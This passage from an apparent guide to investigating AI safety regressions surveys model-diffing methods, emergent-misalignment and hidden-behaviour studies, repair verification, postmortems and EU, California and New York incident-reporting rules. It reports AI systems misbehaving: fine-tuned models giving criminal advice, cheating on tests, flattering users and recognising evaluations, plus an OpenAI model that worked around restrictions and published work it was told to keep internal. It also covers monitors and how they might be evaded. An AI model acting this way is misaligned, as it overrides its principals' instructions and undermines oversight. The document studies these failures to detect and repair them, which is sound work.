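The good examples help a lot, including in scenarios the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is much weaker. Guessing would give 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% may just mean that the model lost a slight preference for the safe action. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind, and the rise didn't appear in the other scenarios.

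All four models then had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Post-training had a mixed effect, and made the model with good examples slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which covered misuse, such as toxic requests, but not deception or seeking power.

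Post-training also reversed one of the comparisons. After it, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Someone who tested only the pretrained models would have wrongly concluded that those documents made the final product worse.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a similar experiment on a larger scale. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI behaviour, trained another on the same number about bad behaviour, and skipped this step for the third. It then trained all three to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

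On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on the documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and suggests that using more documents, or introducing them earlier, might have a stronger effect.

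The two experiments differed in model size, amount of invented text and later training, so they don't show why the effect faded. They do give a team tracing a regression a reason to put each retrained model through the rest of training before testing it on the behaviour users reported, because a dataset can change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions and have no measurable effect on what the finished model does.

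## Comparing the internal workings of the old and new model

Retraining is expensive, so a team needs to identify likely causes of the regression before it starts. If it has both sets of weights, it can look for these causes by comparing how the old and new models process the same text internally.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes text in layers. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. A single number rarely has a recognisable meaning, but many concepts seem to correspond to directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers. The strength of a direction *d* in an activation *a* is the dot product *a*·*d*. If *a* = (3, 1) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

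Models appear to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that tries to disentangle them. It learns a large collection of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

*a* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

where almost all the strengths *z* are zero. Each direction in the collection is a feature. To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages on which it is strongest, so its name is their interpretation.

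Anthropic's researchers define model diffing in Transformer Circuits Thread as analysing the internal representations of two models to understand how they differ. A feature may appear, disappear or change in strength. Both models need the same complete input, as in a replay.

### The emergent misalignment study

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, looked for the cause inside the model.

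Researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave every copy the same 44 test questions. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

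Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Some of the resulting models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

A team that received complaints about the bank robbery would have little reason to suspect the car advice, and a search of that data for crime would probably find nothing.

### Comparing features before and after training

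Wang and colleagues looked for the link in five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. Theirs had 2.1 million features.
2. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 questions and average each feature's strength in each model.
3. Rank the features by how much they increased and keep the top 1,000.
4. Steer the model with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations (*a* + *αd*) while the model writes. Grade the replies, and keep *α* low enough that at most 10% are incoherent.
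5. Keep the features that most affect the misbehaviour and read the passages that activate them.

The strongest of the ten remaining features, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several others involved sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that weakening the feature almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code but was less effective against the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on bad legal advice.

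The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. It also gave an early warning, becoming substantially more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad. The misalignment score stayed at zero until the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored zero on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active in it than in a comparison model, and other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive.

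The researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already found it in badly misaligned models, but a team facing an unknown regression would not know this. As a partial check, the researchers ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. The misbehaviour was known, frequent and easy to grade, and the training between the two versions was short and narrow.

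A comparison that looks only for features that strengthened can miss part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features related to a helpful assistant weakened after training on bad advice, and that these features are causally linked to aligned behaviour. The autoencoder may also fit the new model badly, since it learned its features from the old one. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, proposes training the old autoencoder further and looking for the features that change, though it presents its results as preliminary.

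### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models from the start. Its input is a pair of activations, one from each model, for the same token. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe the standard version, which works like this:

1. One encoder per model converts its activation into a score for every feature. The crosscoder averages the two sets of scores and keeps only the highest.
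2. One decoder per model rebuilds that model's activation from the surviving scores. Every feature *i* therefore has two directions, *d*ᵢ(old) and *d*ᵢ(new).
3. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make the total error small:

‖*a*(old) − *â*(old)‖² + ‖*a*(new) − *â*(new)‖²,

where *â* is the rebuilt activation. Some versions add a penalty for active features instead of keeping a fixed number of them.

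The output is a list of features, each with a number that shows which model uses it:

*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ(new)‖ ÷ (‖*d*ᵢ(old)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(new)‖).

If a feature's direction has length 0.9 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one, *R* is 0.9, which suggests that the update introduced the feature. Features that both models share have an *R* near 0.5.

A high *R* can be an artefact. The penalty for active features can shrink a direction to almost nothing in a model that does represent the concept, or split a shared concept into separate features that each seem to belong to one model. In either case, the team would think the update had created a concept that the old model already represented. Kassem and colleagues keep a fixed number of features to avoid these problems.

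A crosscoder can also miss a real change. Most of what a model represents is the same before and after a narrow update, so a crosscoder can lower its error most by using its limited features for what the two models share. Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the features for differences. They also add a second error term, which measures how well the reserved features alone predict *a*(new) − *a*(old), and they run both models on replies written by each model.

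They tested this on ten small open models, each with a planted change. Some had learned a false fact or a secret word, and others had become misaligned through bad advice. One had learned to like cats from training on sequences of numbers. The method succeeded on a model if it found at least one feature that was active on relevant text and changed the planted behaviour when steered. It succeeded on all ten models, while an older variant succeeded on six and a standard crosscoder on four. The paper gives both four and five for a second standard crosscoder.

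The researchers also compared two identical copies of a Llama model. The reserved features' *R* stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference. These are good results, but the researchers knew what they had to find, and by default they included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training, though they report similar results without it. The evidence for the liking for cats was weaker, because strengthening the feature in the original model also produced affection for dogs and elephants.

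In the models misaligned by bad advice, researchers found one feature that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. Strengthening the refusal feature made the models turn down harmless questions, and weakening it made them comply with jailbreaks. A change to this one feature could therefore make a product refuse too often or too rarely.

Crosscoders can also compare models with different designs, which matters when an update replaces the whole model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes training crosscoders on 100 million matched pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

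### Attribution from a bad reply

The feature that changed most between versions may have little to do with the reply that worries a team. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from the bad reply and estimate which features made the model write it. Their method needs only the misbehaving model and an autoencoder:

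1. Find prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and save one reply of each kind.
2. For each feature, estimate how much less likely the bad reply would become if the feature's strength fell to its average over many prompts.
3. Do the same for the good reply and subtract the result. Average this difference over all the prompts.
4. Steer with the 100 highest-scoring features and grade new replies, as a separate test of cause.

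An exact answer in step 2 would take a separate run for each of about 2 million features. The researchers approximate it with the gradient:

*δ*ᵢ = −(*g*·*d*ᵢ) × ((*a* − *ā*)·*d*ᵢ).

Here *a* is the activation at one token of the prompt, *ā* is the average activation, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the reply with respect to *a* instead of the weights. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and each unit lowers the loss on the bad reply by 0.2. Then *δ* is 0.6, and returning the feature to its average would make the reply about e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times less likely. A feature that could encourage the bad reply but is at its average in this prompt scores zero.

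The researchers tried this on two models. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first, which had become misaligned after training on wrong health information. They used 148 pairs for the second, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, much as GPT-4o did in April 2025. In both cases, more of the method's top 100 features affected the behaviour when steered than of the 100 features whose activity differed most from an aligned model's.

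The same feature came first in both cases. It was active on angry political argument, and the researchers called it "provocative". Strengthening it in aligned models raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable endorsement by 40. These two faults look very different to users, so a team that investigated them separately could miss a shared mechanism.

The approximation assumes that the loss changes at a steady rate as the feature gets weaker, and it can be badly wrong when it doesn't. The method also needs a supply of bad replies, which are hard to collect if the harm occurs once in 100,000 replies. And because the method examines only one model, a team would have to run the old model on the same prompts to find out whether the feature's influence is new.

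### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors start from a named trait, such as sycophancy. Given a description of the trait, software elicits replies that show it and replies that don't, then subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first. The result is a direction *v* for the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several uses for these vectors, including detecting a shift in the model's character before it starts a reply and screening data before training.

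To screen a dataset, a team can run each training reply through the model, calculate *a*·*v*, and read the highest-scoring replies first, much as in Xiao and Aranguri's activation ranking for OLMo 2. Screening can find only the traits the team thought to describe.

A high score also doesn't prove that an example would cause harm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated 23 features that could cause misalignment. The top pages often concerned villains, domination or abuse. Fine-tuning on a feature's top pages strengthened that feature in 21 of the 23 cases. But the researchers also turned the pages for three of these features into questions and answers, keeping the original content and tone. Models trained on these showed little misalignment, and many of their replies were incoherent.

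GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these made Gemma 3, a Google model, misaligned in 10.4% of replies, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random pages. The subject of the text therefore mattered, but so did either its form or its having been written by a model. Filtering the data by subject alone would remove many harmless pages.

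### From a changed feature to a cause

Vetter and colleagues also tested how often a changed feature can cause misalignment. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice and fine-tuned matching copies on good advice about the same subjects, so that a feature that only responds to medical language would rise in both and cancel out. From the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject, they selected those whose descriptions seemed relevant, 126 in total across the four models. Only 25 of these, about 20%, caused misalignment when strengthened. The size of a feature's change did not predict the effect of steering with it. A team comparing two releases of a product has no matching copy to cancel out irrelevant changes, so it should expect many more of them.

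Steering with an irrelevant feature can change a model's behavior by causing general damage, so steering experiments need a control. When the researchers steered with 50 random features per model from the same pool, the average misalignment rate in the three smaller models was at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. The selected features therefore had a specific effect, beyond any general damage from steering.

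Even then, steering shows what a feature can do at the chosen strength. One feature in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, but training on harmful advice had produced at most 35%. The experiment establishes that the feature can cause the behaviour, and leaves open how much of the behaviour it caused in the trained model. A more direct test is to return the feature to its old level in the new model and calculate

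share explained = (*p*(new) − *p*(reset)) ÷ (*p*(new) − *p*(old)).

Suppose the old chatbot leaves out the warning about stopping a medicine in 1.0% of replies and the new one in 4.0%. If resetting one feature lowers the new model's rate to 2.2%, that feature accounts for 1.8 points of the 3.0-point increase, or 60%. The shares of several features may add up to more or less than 100%, for the same reason that the separate effects of a model and a prompt may not add up to their combined effect.

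Stopping a behaviour is weaker evidence about its cause when the intervention would stop almost any misbehaviour. Vetter and colleagues lowered one Llama model's misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% by strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant. A strong enough push towards refusal would also prevent most harmful replies, whatever their cause.

None of these tests identifies the training change responsible. In OpenAI's study, wrong answers about health, law, cars and several other subjects all strengthened the toxic persona feature, so finding it in a new model wouldn't show which data to remove. The full pattern of features might narrow the search a little, because answers that were obviously wrong tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong ones tended to activate a feature for understatement.

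Repairing a model doesn't show what caused the regression. Wang and colleagues misaligned a model by training it on insecure code, then almost eliminated the misalignment by training it on 120 examples of secure code. A similarly small amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5%, although bad health advice had played no part in the problem. To find the cause, the team would still have to compare checkpoints and retrain, tracking both the feature and the behaviour.

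### Reading the outputs instead

A simpler approach is to give both versions the same prompts and have a language model describe how their replies differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a method that passes the replies through another model's autoencoder and looks for features that differ. Neither method examined the inside of the models being compared. Using 1,000 real prompts from WildChat, both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice had begun to recommend harmful actions, even though it did so in only 3.4% of its replies to a separate set of prompts. Only the language model reported that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

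Both methods missed the planted change in a second model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman. The researchers later found that the model never stated this assumption in its replies to the prompts, so the change could not be found from those replies. They think examining the model's internals might have worked.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives less encouraging evidence for internal tools. The researchers trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

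With only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue raised the success rate to 58.0%, the most of any addition. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Five internal tools together raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models trained harder not to confess. Steering the models towards honesty gave the lowest success rate, 22.3%, partly because it made them confess to faults they didn't have.

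Autoencoders helped in some cases. In one group of models, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 by using an autoencoder, and in 15 by writing varied openings for the model's replies. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for programming problems, but the investigator did not guess that the model was writing answers that only worked on the test cases.

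None of these tools compared a model with its earlier version, so *AuditBench* doesn't measure how well model diffing works. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than one that could only ask questions. They also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a real update would. For most regressions, it makes sense to compare outputs first and examine the internals when the outputs don't explain the problem or the team suspects the model is hiding something.

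### Use in release reviews, and who can do it

Anthropic used model diffing in a real release review, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the model's internal representations changed during training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the finding that the model became more aware of being evaluated as post-training went on, and that features related to evaluations were active more often. Anthropic then suppressed representations of this kind and measured the effect on the model's behaviour, including in scenarios designed to tempt it. If a model behaves worse when these representations are suppressed, its good scores may depend partly on recognising evaluations. In another safety report, Anthropic examined the internal features behind destructive actions and how post-training affected those actions.

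Anthropic can do these reviews because it has the weights. A team needs the weights of both versions to compare features or train a crosscoder, and those of at least the new version to use attribution. It also needs an autoencoder or the resources to train one. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens of text for each of their small models. Researchers who study open models can often download both the weights and a ready-made autoencoder. Most outside teams, including companies that build products on a closed model, receive only the model's replies.

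They can still compare those replies. Kempf and colleagues did so for two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes in style, such as a rise in the share of replies with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. Finding a safety regression this way would require prompts likely to provoke it, as with tests of endpoints.

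## Repairing the cause, verifying the repair and reporting it

To keep an update's improvements without the regression, a company has to remove the cause and check that the unsafe behaviour has gone. If the harm was serious enough, the company may also have to report the incident to a regulator.

### Choosing a lasting repair

The choice depends mainly on which layer the cause is in. The times in this table are rough.

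| Repair | Suitable cause | Usual time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the code | A bug in the harness or serving software | Hours to weeks | May expose another bug |
| Rewrite instructions | A harmful line in the system prompt | Hours to days | Other products may keep the old line |
| Change a filter | A rule or threshold that lets a known harm through | Hours to days | May block harmless replies and miss new forms of the harm |
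| Remove a reward | A reward signal that favours the behaviour | Weeks | Later training data may already contain the behaviour |
| Filter the data | Training examples that teach the behaviour | Weeks | Other examples may teach the same thing |
| Train further on safe examples | A fault in the weights with no clear source | Days to weeks | May suppress the behaviour and leave its cause in place |

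To remove a reward or filter data, the company has to return to a checkpoint from before the suspect stage and repeat the training from there. Further training is quicker because it starts from the current weights, and it can work even if nobody has found the cause. For example, training on correct health advice repaired the model misaligned by insecure code. But if the cause is still unknown, the company may train its next model on the same bad data.

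When two changes combine to cause a regression, the team can choose which to repair. In the example of the chatbot that left out warnings about stopping a medicine, restoring the old prompt lowers the failure rate from 4.0% to 1.4% within hours, but the problem could return if somebody later adds another instruction to keep answers short. Training the model to put essential warnings first, so that it keeps them when it shortens a reply, would be a more lasting repair.

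### When a prompt patch is enough

If a harmful instruction caused the regression, deleting it may be enough to repair the product. The team should check that the model behaves acceptably with no system prompt and with several unrelated ones, and that no other product contains the same instruction.

Adding an instruction to counteract a fault in the weights is riskier. Suppose a model encourages dangerous decisions in 4% of test conversations, and a new line in the chatbot's prompt reduces this to 0.5%. The rate will still be 4% for customers who use the model through the API without that line, and in the company's next product unless someone copies the line into its prompt.

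An instruction can also lose its effect during a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A patch that works in the first reply therefore also needs testing after many turns.

The patch can also make the fault in the weights harder to notice. Monitors will record the 0.5% rate, so the fault will look almost solved, and the team training the next model may not know about it. To prevent this, the company can keep a test without the patch in its regression suite and calculate

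*h* = *p*(without patch) − *p*(with patch)

for every new checkpoint. Here *h* is 3.5 percentage points. If it stays there from one model to the next, the weights haven't improved, and if it falls close to zero because the model has become safe without the patch, the company can remove the line.

A patch can still be a reasonable permanent fix for a mild fault, especially in a model the company will soon retire. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins did little harm, although the habit had returned in GPT-5.5. If a fault could kill someone, the company should treat the patch as temporary and repair the weights.

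### Verifying the repair

A repaired product can appear safe because the repair worked, because the tests were too easy, or because something else changed at the same time. A team can distinguish these possibilities in five steps:

1. Run the same requests through the product before and after the repair, with the same grader. The failure should appear before the repair, and afterwards its rate should return to the level of the last good version.
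2. Test fresh variants that nobody used while designing the repair, including other wordings, languages and lengths of conversation.
3. Check that other safety and usefulness measures hold, including the over-refusal rate.
4. Put the suspected cause back into a test copy of the repaired product. The failure should return.
5. Release the repair to a small share of traffic, compare it with the version still serving everyone else, and expand only if the failure rate stays low.

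The first step requires enough replies to rule out a partial repair. Suppose 12 of 1,000 replies from the repaired chatbot leave out the warning. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The true rate could be back at the old version's 1.0%, or more than a third of the 3-point regression could remain. Before testing, the team should decide how much of the regression it would tolerate, then collect enough replies to rule out anything larger.

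The third step matters because a repair can cause a new regression. A chatbot trained to warn people about stopping medicines might start giving alarming warnings about vitamins, or refuse to discuss side effects. The team should include harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones in this step, because overcaution is most likely to appear there.

Restoring the cause is the step teams are most likely to skip, because the product already seems to work. But if they changed the prompt, the filter and the model together, only this test will show which change mattered. Teams need to interpret the result carefully when causes interact. If the retrained model now puts warnings first, restoring the instruction to keep answers short may do no damage, even if it did with the unrepaired model. The team should therefore test the instruction with both models.

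If the fault is in the weights, restoring the cause means training again with the suspect reward or data, which may cost too much at full scale. Training a smaller model costs less, but that model may not show the behaviour. If the team can't afford either test, it should report that the repair worked and that the cause is still only probable.

The staged rollout has to run longer when the harm is rarer. In the chatbot example, the update raised the rate of replies encouraging people to stop essential medicine from 1 to 4 in 100,000. If the new version handles 5% of 10 million daily replies, it would produce about 5 of these a day if fully repaired and about 20 if unrepaired. If the monitors catch them all, one day is usually enough to tell the two apart. A partial repair that left the rate at 1.5 in 100,000 would produce 7 or 8 a day, and the team would need about six days for an 80% chance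 of detecting the remaining problem.

### Overfitting to the incident

A repair overfits when it works much better on the examples from the incident than on similar requests. Suppose the team has 60 conversations about five medicines in which the chatbot left out a warning. When the team reruns them many times, the warning is missing from 40% of replies. The team adds an instruction about those five medicines, and the rate falls to 2%. On equally difficult conversations about other medicines, the rate falls only from 40% to 30%.

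Rerunning only known failures can also make a useless repair look effective. If each of the 60 conversations fails 40% of the time, about 36 would pass a single rerun without any repair, so the team should rerun them on the unrepaired version too.

The usual protection is to set some examples aside before designing the repair. The team should split the examples by incident, not by conversation. Ten paraphrases of one complaint test almost the same thing, so using five to design the repair and five to test it would make the test too easy. The people choosing the repair also shouldn't see results on the set-aside examples until they have made their choice. If they try ten repairs on those examples and keep the one with the best score, that score will partly reflect luck.

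Once the repair passes verification, the team can add the incident's examples to the regression suite. The suite will need new variants from time to time, particularly if later models train on the published examples.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes how the company turned failures into tests. OpenAI had given some staff limited access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one sometimes kept looking for a way round it. It once published work after being told to share it only inside the company. The release evaluations hadn't captured this behaviour, and safeguards that judged one action at a time could miss a harmful sequence of steps that each looked acceptable.

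OpenAI paused access while it built adversarial evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

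OpenAI also claims that improvement on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. If so, the evaluations measured something more general than the original incidents. The claim is plausible, because the tests copied the length and conditions of real work. But OpenAI gives no before-and-after scores, and it changed the monitoring and the user controls as well as the model, any of which could have contributed to the improvement.

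The replay is also a limited test of the safeguards because it used situations from the original incidents, which provide little evidence of how the safeguards would work in new ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same action each time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. To measure the safeguards' effect properly, the company would therefore need many replays with the old safeguards and many with the new ones.

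The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing its account, but argued that the repair treated symptoms. He wrote that companies that use each incident only to patch the latest problem are "sitting on a time bomb". He thought the model pursued its task even when this meant overriding its instructions, and that forgetting those instructions couldn't be the whole explanation. A monitor may catch such attempts without making the model less likely to make them. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, but expects more capable models to find ways past it.

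OpenAI's account partly answers this. The company did retrain the model, and says that better memory for instructions kept it aligned over longer runs. When the account appeared, Dean W. Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the answer was careful measurement, monitoring, engineering and transparency, with "neither alarmism nor complacency". Another employee, who posts as roon, thought it a good sign for safety that OpenAI had withdrawn a popular system even though this slowed its own work.

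These replies defend the response but don't show that the underlying tendency has gone. To test that, OpenAI could give the original and retrained models the same new tasks in an isolated environment, without the monitor, and count how often each tries to get round a restriction. A large fall in attempts would answer much of thezvi's criticism. If attempts stayed as common and the monitor only stopped more of them, he would be right about this repair. OpenAI published no such comparison for this model.

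The break-in at Hugging Face the same month makes the criticism harder to dismiss, because it shows that stopping this kind of behaviour in one setting may not stop it in another. It doesn't show that the repair failed, since it happened in a cybersecurity evaluation, not in the internal deployment that OpenAI had repaired.

### What a postmortem should contain

A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and what the company will do about them. This table shows what one might contain for the earlier example of the chatbot that left out warnings, with some invented details added.

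| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeline | When the update reached each share of users, when failures began, when staff noticed, and when each countermeasure took effect |
| Trigger | The new model and the new prompt launched on the same day |
| Contributing causes | The new model put warnings last, and the prompt asked for short answers |
| Missed checks | Testers tried the new model only with the old prompt |
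| Evidence | Failure rates of 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.4% and 4.0% for the four combinations, with the number of replies behind each |
| Confidence | High that both changes mattered, moderate that the position of the warnings explains why |
| Rejected explanations | A change in what people asked, because the rate also rose on old requests |
| Owners of follow-up | One named person will test every new model and prompt together, starting by a stated date |

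The trigger and the causes need separate entries because the trigger is often an ordinary event. Launching two changes on one day isn't dangerous by itself, and a rule against it wouldn't stop the same changes from interacting if they launched a week apart. Checks that failed to catch the fault also need their own entry. Anthropic's later controls for Claude Code, for example, dealt mostly with the tests and reviews that had missed the faults.

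A postmortem is more useful to the next investigator if it records how confident the team was in its conclusions and which explanations it rejected. If the company later finds that its grader was faulty, it can see which conclusions depended on that grader. Each rejected explanation should come with the result that ruled it out, because "We found no evidence of a serving fault" could mean either that engineers tested every type of server or that they didn't check at all.

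Follow-up tasks also need a date and a measurable result, so that people can tell whether they have been done. "Improve safety testing" has neither and can stay on a list for years. A better version would be "Add 500 long conversations about medicines to the safety tests by June 1, and block any release that leaves out significantly more warnings than the last."

### What independent investigators could verify

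When a company writes its own postmortem, even honest staff may favour an explanation that makes the fault look narrow and already repaired. xAI, for example, blamed three lines of Grok's instructions but published no test of how much the model contributed. Lawyers may also remove details that could help someone sue.

An independent investigator with access to the preserved versions could check much of what outsiders now have to take on trust:

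- Server records would show whether the failures began when the company says they did, and whether its change log is complete.
- Replays chosen by the investigator would show whether restoring the suspected cause brings the failure back.
- Graders who don't know which version wrote each reply could check the published failure rates.
- A second visit some months later would show whether the company had carried out its follow-up.

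The investigator could run the tests on the company's own computers, without taking private conversations away, and publish only totals and invented examples. But they couldn't recover logs that the company had deleted, and would rarely have the resources to repeat a large training run, so some explanations of a fault in the weights would remain uncertain.

Independence also needs a definition. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models, defines an "independent external" person as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A consultancy that got much of its income from the company wouldn't qualify.

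Outside investigations are possible. Canada's Privacy Commissioner investigated Grok's image editing, and METR, which evaluates AI models, has published its own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for powerful general-purpose models and for AI systems in high-risk uses. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a deadline in days for these models, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI* does. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the law.

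The code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, even indirectly. A reasonable suspicion is enough to start them, so the company can't wait until it has found the root cause. The initial report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs involved and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

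Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must not, before informing the authorities, investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team that repeatedly edited the only copy of a system prompt could easily break this rule, so it should save the original and experiment on copies. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, so the article's original start date of August 2, 2026 may no longer hold.

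The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the EU AI Act on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company that builds on another firm's model can complain to the Commission if it suspects the provider has broken the rules for general-purpose models. Employees and contractors can report concerns anonymously.

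### Legal duties in California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
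- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test intended to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

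New York's law uses the same definitions but has a shorter deadline. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

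| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| EU Article 73 | Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
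| EU Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| EU Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

In both states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

These laws will give the public only limited information about causes. Both states exempt the incident reports from public-records requests. From 2028, New York will publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. Both states' reporting forms must include the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, but they don't have to include a root cause.

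### Regressions below the thresholds

Most safety regressions would probably not trigger any of these duties. The table applies the texts to several kinds of regression, though a regulator or court might read the texts differently.

| Regression | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| More flattery or fewer hotline numbers, with no known injury | Below the threshold | Below |
| A chatbot's advice to stop a medicine contributes to one death | Reportable | Probably below |
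| An image generator makes more sexualised pictures of real people | Possibly reportable, if it breaches fundamental rights or seriously harms someone's mental health | Below |
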